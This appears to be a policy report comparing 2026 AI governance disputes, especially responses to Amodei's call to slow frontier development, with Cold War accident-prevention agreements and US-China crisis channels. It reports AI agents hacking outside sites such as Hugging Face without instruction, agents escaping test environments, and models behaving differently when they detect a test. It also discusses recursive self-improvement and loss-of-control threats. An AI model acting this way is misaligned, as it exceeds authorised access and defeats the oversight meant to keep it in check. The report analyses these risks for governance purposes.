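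Poorer countries nevertheless have a real complaint. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven non-UN initiatives on international AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of them. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. He described WAICO as a natural development of Xi's 2023 Initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution. Tokayev's praise counts for less because Kazakhstan borders China and trades heavily with it, whereas Guterres had no such reason to speak well of a rival forum.

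Both cases can be right, since a country may gain useful training while China gains a customer. But the benefit is small. Xi's 5,000 training places over five years, if divided evenly among the roughly 130 developing countries in the UN's Group of 77, would train about eight people per country each year. This could help a small regulator with three AI specialists, but it will not give any country a domestic AI industry.

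WAICO also gives its members a voice, but only in discussions of training, standards and trade. They cannot decide whether Moonshot releases its next model with open weights, or what OpenAI must test before it gives an agent internet access, although mistakes in either case could harm them. China has not offered them much more influence over the development of frontier AI than the United States has.

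The American refusal helps China's argument. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue would let poorer countries take part in AI governance without a Chinese host, but the United States voted against the panel's appointment. Governments that want a say therefore have fewer alternatives to WAICO in Shanghai. How much influence they gain by joining will depend partly on WAICO's decision-making procedures and on whether its smaller members ever use them to overrule China.

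## The September 2026 call to slow AI development and how governments answered

On 12 September 2026, about two months after governments signed the WAICO agreement, Dario Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company that makes the Claude models. Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry both replied within two days, so their reactions to the same proposal about civilian AI can be compared.

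### What Amodei proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Amodei thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

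He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners asked for one, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

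The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they could check training as well as finished models. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help because some of this would be legally difficult, most obviously under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while recognizing that compliance is hard to verify.

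Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, but also that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, reports in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* that in the meantime he wants the United States to sell China no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against chip smuggling, remote use of data centres abroad, model theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He thinks these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

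Amodei treats that lead as the limit on slowing down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts American companies "several months ahead". That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and a slowdown could let Chinese projects pull ahead well before tighter controls had widened the gap. On these figures, democracies cannot get the time he wants unless China slows down too, which makes coordination with China more important to his plan than its place at the end suggests.

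Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But OhmyNews points out that Altman and Musk endorsed pacing without saying they also backed the measures against China.

Some Western critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and was preparing to go public. A company in that position has less to lose from a slowdown than its rivals.

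### The Chinese replies

On Monday 14 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said, in The Korea Times' translation, that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In Chinese, he objected to "threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*), which could mean claims that AI is dangerous or that China is. He probably meant the latter, because the question had mentioned Amodei's remarks about China.

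The reporter had also changed Amodei's claim when asking the question. In Xinhua's version, the reporter said Amodei had written that China "keeping its lead" (*baochi lingxian*) in AI would endanger American security. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, changed this to a claim that China's AI development posed the threat. Amodei had written about a hypothetical lead, since he does not think China is ahead. Chinese readers therefore got a harsher claim than his, though the original would hardly have reassured them, because he does want to keep Chinese AI well behind.

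The next day, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, a Bloomberg reporter asked for a fuller view and for China's assessment of risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Guo took the risks of AI much more seriously in his second answer. Using the words of Xi's July speech, he called for prompt safeguards against loss of control, and he added that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone. In Rediff's account, Guo did not address biological weapons beyond a general promise to prevent "abuse and misuse".

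The two answers are consistent. China accepts that AI could get out of control but denies that its own progress is the problem. Guo did not say in either answer, as the press reported them, whether companies should slow down. OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objects to an American company setting the speed limit, not to a speed limit itself. That may be right, but a government that did not intend to slow down and preferred not to say so would have given much the same answers.

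The state press was blunter than the ministry. Laurie Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that on 13 September, before the ministry had spoken, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control worldwide. Even this hostile editorial therefore treated loss of control as a real danger, and used it as a reason to give China access to technology. A second commentary two days later accused Amodei of protecting a technological monopoly for profit.

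*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who thought that Amodei and Trump both wanted to keep China behind. One, the telecoms specialist Ma Jihua, predicted that "No company will actually slow down." He was partly wrong. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused training of new models after disclosing in July that internal models had hacked outside sites. They largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Ma could fairly answer that Amodei was not proposing a pause that each company ends when it sees fit.

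### Why many Chinese experts distrust the warnings

American companies have given China reasons for suspicion. In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (the Chinese Communist Party). A reader in Beijing may well wonder whether safety was the company's first concern. An analysis from Fudan University discusses an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to verification. The analysis notes that such a pause would need both the United States and China, but also says the company has long been building a "safety narrative".

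Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, the American argument for getting ahead first can postpone a slowdown indefinitely. It also gives China little reason to cooperate, because American policy would be weakening China's position throughout the talks.

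Confidence in the state is another source of scepticism. Kuo, in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and arresting those responsible. The government could probably do all of this inside China, but a blackout there would not stop copies running on servers abroad. The botnet that Amodei fears would also, by definition, be spread across other people's computers.

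Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's security research centre is less dismissive. He told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures can be justified on security and intellectual property grounds, but that they become competition policy if they are judged by whether they delay China. He thinks the two countries agree that safety matters but disagree about how it relates to development and who defines the rules. He would start with a few verifiable risks that neither side wants.

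Other Chinese experts sound much closer to the Western warnings. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, spoke of a risk of human extinction at a 2024 panel in Beijing and wanted more money for safety research, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, warns in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* that some models can already carry out attacks on their own. He thinks the usual method of finding and fixing weaknesses after a system is built is becoming inadequate, because more capable models bring new weaknesses. Amodei gave a similar reason for wanting more time, and Global Times had attacked him. But Dong asked for safety work to start earlier in development, not for slower development.

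### The December forum in Hong Kong

Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier AI development generally, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

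Two days later, senior Chinese advisers responded at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, the laboratory director who has taught the Politburo about AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's report of 3 December that he did not want restrictions "simply because of one concern or another". Gao's position goes further than the government's usual formula, which gives development and security equal weight.

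Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which also draws on the Post. A system that designs its own successor without people could plausibly do both, so Gao's exception covers some of what Amodei wants to limit. Xue Lan, who chaired the session, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a regulator who waits for proof that a system can rewrite its goals may get it too late.

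Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison supports more intervention than he seems to want. Regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and they ground a type they think is unsafe, as China's regulator did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before any other national regulator. Under a similar system for AI, officials could block a product until its maker had shown that it was safe, regardless of market demand.

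Chinese laboratories are working on recursive self-improvement, the development that most worries Amodei. Five days after his first essay, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map for it, CNA reports. In the first stage, a system carries out improvements that engineers have designed. In the last, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves AI. The researchers want strict safeguards, including verified test environments, and give no timetable. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models for uncontrolled AI research, so, much like Anthropic, it is helping to build the capability while testing for its risks.

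### Washington, Brussels and London

Trump rejected the idea on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he said there could be guardrails, but that "negative forces" were promoting dangers that would never happen. He also said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart president". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder, saying that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead of China.

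Sixteen days after dismissing the warnings, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. It does not slow AI development. Trump opposed global regulation again at APEC in November.

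The European Union had binding rules before the dispute began. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes loss of control among the risks to assess. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

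These rules also apply to Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe, even free ones. But the threshold measures how much computing went into training, which is only a rough guide to danger. Grunewald describes Chinese researchers as very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware, so a Chinese model might be as capable as an American one and still fall under the line. (The Commission can designate a model below it, but has to notice the model first.)

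Britain has no law for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation. In May 2024, Britain and South Korea also persuaded 16 companies to promise that they would define thresholds of intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. One was the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. In September 2026, according to CNA, Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system". This does not break the promise, but it makes it urgent to know where Z.ai's threshold lies.

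The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives an example of such a threshold. One sign of "Critical" self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have broadly similar policies. These thresholds are more specific than anything the American or Chinese government has published on self-improvement, but the company that wants to release a model usually also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the company can rewrite its policy.

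### Where the positions meet

The table covers civilian AI, and "US government" means the federal government.

| | What must stay under human control | Named threshold | Legal force | View on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | All AI, in Xi's speeches; final decisions at critical stages, in the safety framework | No capability limit; the framework grades risk mainly by use | The framework is guidance; developers must file public models with the regulator before launch | The ministry avoids the question; Gao and Gong oppose it |
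| US government | No general requirement for frontier AI | None in the accord | The accord is voluntary | Trump opposes it |
| EU | High-risk systems, whose users must be able to override and stop them, once those duties apply | 10²⁵ operations in training, for general-purpose models | Binding, with fines | The AI Act has no speed limit, but the Commission can restrict a model |
| UK | No general requirement for frontier AI | None in law; asked companies to set their own | Testing and company promises are voluntary | No speed limit; relies on testing |
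| Leading US laboratories | Varies; OpenAI's policy covers models that improve themselves | Company thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" | Voluntary | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI support it |

The clearest agreement between Beijing and Washington is that neither intends to slow AI development. Trump wants to stay ahead and Gao wants China to develop, and both goals imply that laboratories should keep going. China has the stronger means of slowing development if it changes its mind, because its regulator can keep a model off the market by not accepting its filing. So far, the regulator has used this power mainly to control content.

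There is also agreement about incidents. Amodei and TC260 both cite agents that broke out of test environments and entered outside systems as evidence of danger. Gong wants companies to report incidents, EU law already requires it for the largest models, and Amodei would have his evaluators do it. They could probably all agree that an agent entering someone else's network without permission should be reported. This would be useful even if they never agreed on how fast AI should develop, because people can accept a report of what happened without believing a forecast.

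Amodei and China appear to agree on cooperation, but they mean different things by it. Amodei wants safety talks while the United States keeps its chip controls, whereas China's idea of fair governance includes removing them. Each can therefore consistently accuse the other of not being serious about cooperation.

People also mean different things by "human control." Suppose Z.ai's self-training system built a more capable successor over a weekend without anyone approving the steps, and an engineer could still switch both systems off on Monday. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 would say the system had crossed their line on autonomous improvement. Gao might restrict it if anyone could show that it had changed its goals. The European Commission could act if Z.ai offered the model in Europe and the model met the conditions for systemic risk. The White House accord would not apply because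 Z.ai did not sign it. Xi's requirement is the hardest to apply. One Chinese official could say the system had been under human control all weekend because the off switch worked, and another could say with equal justification that it had not.

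## How the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the risk of accidents

Rivals that refuse to slow down can still warn each other about accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union made four agreements of this kind between 1963 and 1987, while both kept building nuclear weapons. The agreements covered messages, notifications and the behaviour of ships and aircraft, and none limited the size of an arsenal. They are therefore closer to what Washington and Beijing might accept on AI than the better-known treaties that limited missile numbers.

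### The hotline of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly the two governments communicated. Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the time the White House had drafted a reply, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Both leaders eventually communicated through the media to save time.

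Eight months later their representatives signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* on a direct communications link. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The link was for use in "time of emergency", but the memorandum does not define an emergency or oblige either side to send or answer a message. The United States had argued in December 1962 that the two sides did not need to list such situations in advance.

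The hotline connected teleprinters, not the red telephones shown in films. A telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. The United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines. Each government made the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave them to the other's embassy. Because security depended on the tapes, both sides could use the same machines without revealing how they protected their other secrets.

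During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the Washington-Moscow hotline to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. It was used again during the 1973 war. No one can know whether Soviet commanders would otherwise have misread the fleet's movements, but both governments kept paying to improve the hotline. The Federation of American Scientists describes a later version with two satellite circuits and fax machines that could send maps.

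### The accidents agreement of 1971

No single crisis led to the second agreement. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* explains that a malfunction, a human error, a misread incident or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war despite elaborate precautions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, two working groups at the SALT talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons did the preparatory work. One worked on what each side should tell the other after a nuclear incident, and the second worked on improving the hotline.

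Under the agreement, each government must maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, as it sees fit. It must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. It must announce in advance any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The owner of a weapon involved in an accident must try to make it harmless or destroy it. The two sides use the hotline for urgent messages.

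The duty to report accidents is hard to judge because few publicly known incidents have tested it. In October 1986, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire near Bermuda, and Moscow told Washington the next day. In April of that year, the Soviet government had said nothing about the explosion at the Chernobyl power station until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. The 1971 agreement did not cover civilian reactors, so Moscow's silence did not violate it. An AI agreement limited to military systems would similarly exclude civilian incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

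### Rules for two navies

American and Soviet forces harmed each other for years before the two countries agreed on rules. The naval historian David Winkler found that air clashes between 1945 and 1960 killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators (quoted in Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018). As the Soviet navy grew in the 1960s, ships also collided and aircraft made dangerous passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

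In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith describes how naval staffs negotiated the treaty in two nine-day sessions. He attributes the speed to the practical subject and the lack of political attention. The United States insisted on excluding encounters between submarines, which were among either navy's most secret operations.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 bars crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or shining searchlights on their bridges, and requires ships on surveillance duty to keep a safe distance. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), crews must also signal when submarines are exercising near other vessels and when aircraft are about to take off or land. Each navy must broadcast a warning to mariners, as a rule three to five days ahead, before it does something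 dangerous on the high seas. Complaints go through naval attachés at the embassies, and officers from both navies meet every year to review the incidents.

The agreement does not define a "safe distance" in metres. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet side wanted fixed distances and the US Navy refused. The lack of a fixed distance still causes trouble. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the American destroyer *Porter*, at a height of 300 feet and a speed of more than 500 knots, and the agreement has no numerical limit for judging whether that was too close.

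In the best-known count, Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement entering into force. The agreement may not explain all of this 60% fall. The two navies' representatives signed it during a summit between Nixon and Brezhnev that produced many other agreements. Relations were improving generally, and American forces left Vietnam the following year. The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the two fleets met.

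What happened when relations got worse is more persuasive. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents around the USS *Harlan County*, a ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how the Navy considered postponing the annual review in protest. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that cancelling it might let Moscow claim a breach. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later and skipped the parties. (The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.)

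Three years later, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment came up at an annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was a hawk who wanted a more aggressive navy, which makes his praise for an agreement with Moscow somewhat more credible. He also described how the agreement worked, which can't be learned from the falling number of incidents alone.

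The agreement's rules against accidents did not stop deliberate pressure. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, its ships interfered with the American search for the wreck, and Washington used the agreement to protest, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over rights of passage through Soviet territorial waters. Even so, the American and Russian navies were still holding their annual meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

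The term "safe distance" is no more exact than "under human control" in China's red lines. It worked fairly well because the same kind of people met every year with a list of actual encounters and argued about what the term should have meant in each one. China's leaders have so far offered vague red lines but no regular meeting to work out what they mean in practice.

### Risk reduction centres

John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement as Navy secretary, later became a senator and pressed for the last of the four agreements with fellow senator Sam Nunn. Again, no single event prompted it. Reagan and Gorbachev asked experts to study the idea in 1985, and the two governments signed the agreement in September 1987. Reagan said it created the first new direct channel since the hotline, according to the Reagan Library (1987).

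Each government opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its capital, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one, now Russian, in the defence ministry. The centres began work on 1 April 1988, linked by satellite and equipped with matching fax machines. They exchange routine notifications, starting with notices of the missile launches already covered by the agreements of 1971 and 1972. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* specifies that the centres are not for managing crises. Their staffs meet at least once a year, and either government can withdraw with 12 months' notice.

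The two governments added to the list of notifications without creating a new institution. From 1988 each had to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of its long-range ballistic missiles, according to Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009). A later agreement, whose text the U.S. Department of Defense has posted, requires 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. By February 2023 the State Department had counted more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty alone. Russia suspended that treaty the same month but promised to keep sending launch notices.

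In 2013 the White House announced that the centres would also carry messages about serious cyber incidents, which makes them the closest precedent for AI. In October 2016 Barack Obama used a link built to manage nuclear risks to warn Vladimir Putin against disrupting the American election through hacking. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the warning as a use of the hotline, though press reports at the time described a message through the centres.

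The large number of messages exchanged shows that the centres work, but not that they have prevented a war. A notice also has to reach the right person. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the ministry had not passed the warning on to the radar crews.

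### Sharing the idea of a lock

Washington also wanted Moscow to keep better control of its weapons. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. American officials developed it partly because they worried about weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe, where only a few guards might be protecting a bomb from unauthorised use. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons assigned to NATO.

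That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He explained the principle but not the detailed design. This seemed safe because knowing the principle would not help anyone build a more powerful bomb or unlock an American one. The United States also had an interest in preventing unauthorised Soviet launches, since they would be aimed at Americans. The Soviet Union did build technical barriers against unauthorised use, but it had its own reasons to distrust its officers, so it is unclear how much the speech contributed.

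Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who also studies Chinese AI, compares such decisions in American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the complexity of the technology affects what rivals can share. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech. More complex safety systems depend on know-how that specialists pick up by working together, which exposes more secrets and requires them to trust each other.

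By the 1990s the locks had become more complex and were built deep into the warhead. The Clinton administration decided not to share them with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007. For the same reason, the United States later withheld the locks from Pakistan, although it gave Pakistan other help with nuclear security. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a secret "kill switch". A Chinese laboratory that received American software for shutting down AI agents would probably suspect the same thing immediately.

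Laboratory exchanges between the United States and China also failed. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that China was a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety, and "eager to learn", while the United States led in all three. This imbalance helped the exchanges begin, but made them easy to criticize as helping a rival. They collapsed in the late 1990s, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American and Russian laboratories had more success in the same decade. They were closer to equals, and both governments feared losing track of Soviet nuclear material.

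### How far the comparison with AI holds

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2018 that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the combustion engine, because it can go into almost anything. In 2021, he and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement. These positions are consistent because the naval agreement regulated how crews behaved when they met, and copying that approach does not require believing that an AI model resembles a warhead.

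AI models are harder for governments to count than missiles because they are files. In 2024, Michael Vermeer of RAND compared AI with four earlier technologies and found that nuclear governance is a useful precedent mainly if dangerous AI depends on scarce physical resources, as bombs depend on enriched uranium. If it doesn't, encryption and the internet are better precedents, and governments have had much less success controlling those. Advanced chips are scarce for now, but anyone can copy an open-weight model. This is a serious objection to an AI version of a missile treaty, but a weaker one to an AI version of the four accident agreements, which deal with events. Governments can count the times an AI agent enters another company's network even if nobody knows how many copies of the agent exist.

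A bigger problem is that companies build most frontier AI. Lehman could change how American pilots approached Soviet bombers because the pilots obeyed orders, but the White House accord that some AI companies signed in September is voluntary. The naval agreement offers little guidance on controlling private companies, since its 1973 protocol protected merchant ships mainly by barring the two navies from threatening them. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who used the history of arms control in 2023 to argue for US-China talks on AI, listed private development among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. China's regulators have more power over their companies than American regulators do, so Beijing might be able to promise more than Washington could.

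A notice is more believable when the other side can check it. American satellites could see a Soviet missile launch, and seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. A dangerous test inside an AI laboratory is harder to check, because from outside it may look like any other data centre job, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. An AI system's escape is easier to confirm because it leaves traces on the victim's computers. A US-China channel for such notices could therefore start with incidents that reach someone else's systems, long before the two countries can verify other kinds of notice.

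The weapon locks are a poor guide to most AI safety research, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas training a model to do what people want also makes it more useful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human ratings, a method from alignment research. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A government that gave this method to a rival would have given away a commercial advantage along with the safety benefit.

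Even nuclear locks have this problem to some degree. A leader who trusts the locks may spread weapons over more bases or keep more of them ready. Similarly, an army would be more willing to use AI agents that reliably stopped on command. Sharing the technology that makes them stop would still be good if the alternative were agents that did not stop, but the decision would not be as easy as McNaughton's.

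Some AI safety knowledge could be shared with little risk, like the information in the 1962 speech. In 2025, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues thought that verification methods and shared protocols were the most suitable areas of technical AI safety for rivals to work on together. A common format for incident reports should be safer still. But a detailed report on how an AI agent escaped could serve as instructions for another attack. The two governments would have to decide how much detail to share, as the Pentagon did when it described the lock without handing over the design.

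Kissinger and Allison also worried that AI is advancing too fast for negotiations that take decades, as arms control did. The naval talks took only 18 days of formal sessions, but more than four years passed between the American proposal and the signing, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The United States spent most of those years waiting for Moscow to agree to talk.

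## US-China crisis channels and AI talks before 2026

The United States began seeking similar arrangements with China in the 1990s. In 1998, the two governments signed a maritime agreement and set up a direct line between their presidents. They added a military telephone link in 2008, reached a cyber agreement in 2015 and held one official meeting on AI in 2024. But Chinese officials often failed to answer when something went wrong, and Beijing has repeatedly stopped talks in protest over Taiwan.

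### The maritime agreement and the collision of 2001

When Admiral Joseph Prueher, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, visited China in December 1997, a Chinese naval officer asked what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. Prueher replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

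The two defence ministries signed their *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) a month later. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking". It provides for annual meetings of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings when both sides want them. The suggested topics include avoiding accidents and how ships should communicate when they meet. Unlike the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it contains no rules for crews. It also does not set up an emergency line, and either side can leave with three months' notice.

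On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane, carrying 24 people, landed on Hainan without permission. Prueher, by then the US ambassador in Beijing, did have a telephone number, but he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* that the foreign ministry was not accepting calls from the embassy.

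Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, gives the American side in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). The collision happened on a Sunday, and he later heard that most of China's leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. An assistant foreign minister did not receive Prueher until 7 p.m. Johnson puts the delay at almost 12 hours, but the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) times the collision at 9:07 a.m., which makes the delay just under ten hours.

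The foreign ministry promised that American officials could see the crew the next day, but the officer in charge on Hainan refused, and they did not see the crew until late on the third day. Johnson concluded that the foreign ministry's commitments did not necessarily apply to the defence ministry. Then President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America and the negotiations almost stopped, because nobody else had the authority to settle the matter. China released the crew after 11 days, in exchange for a letter in which the United States said it was sorry about the pilot's death and the landing. The response to an AI emergency could easily be delayed in the same way if the official who answers has no authority over the company or military unit whose system is causing it.

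The United States has also handled a crisis slowly. It bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and its slow and insufficient response made that crisis worse, according to USIP (2019), a research institute that Congress founded. According to the same study, regular communication helped calm the Taiwan Strait crisis, when Prueher had wanted a telephone number, so diplomats were evidently in touch even though the commanders were not.

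The maritime talks have also suffered from a disagreement that better communication cannot fix. The United States wants its surveillance flights near China to be safe, while China wants them to stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese side at an October 2010 meeting rejected the possibility of an accident and said that any collision would be America's fault. Kurt Campbell, a former US official, argued that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain. If so, rules that make encounters predictable would weaken that deterrence, and safety alone may not persuade China to accept them. China's incentives may be changing, since its navy has begun to send intelligence ships into waters off Hawaii and Guam, where it would benefit from the same rules.

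### The military telephone link

The Pentagon proposed a military hotline in February 2004, and China signed an agreement four years later. To use it, one government must first request a call or video conference between senior officials. The other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), though it can respond sooner.

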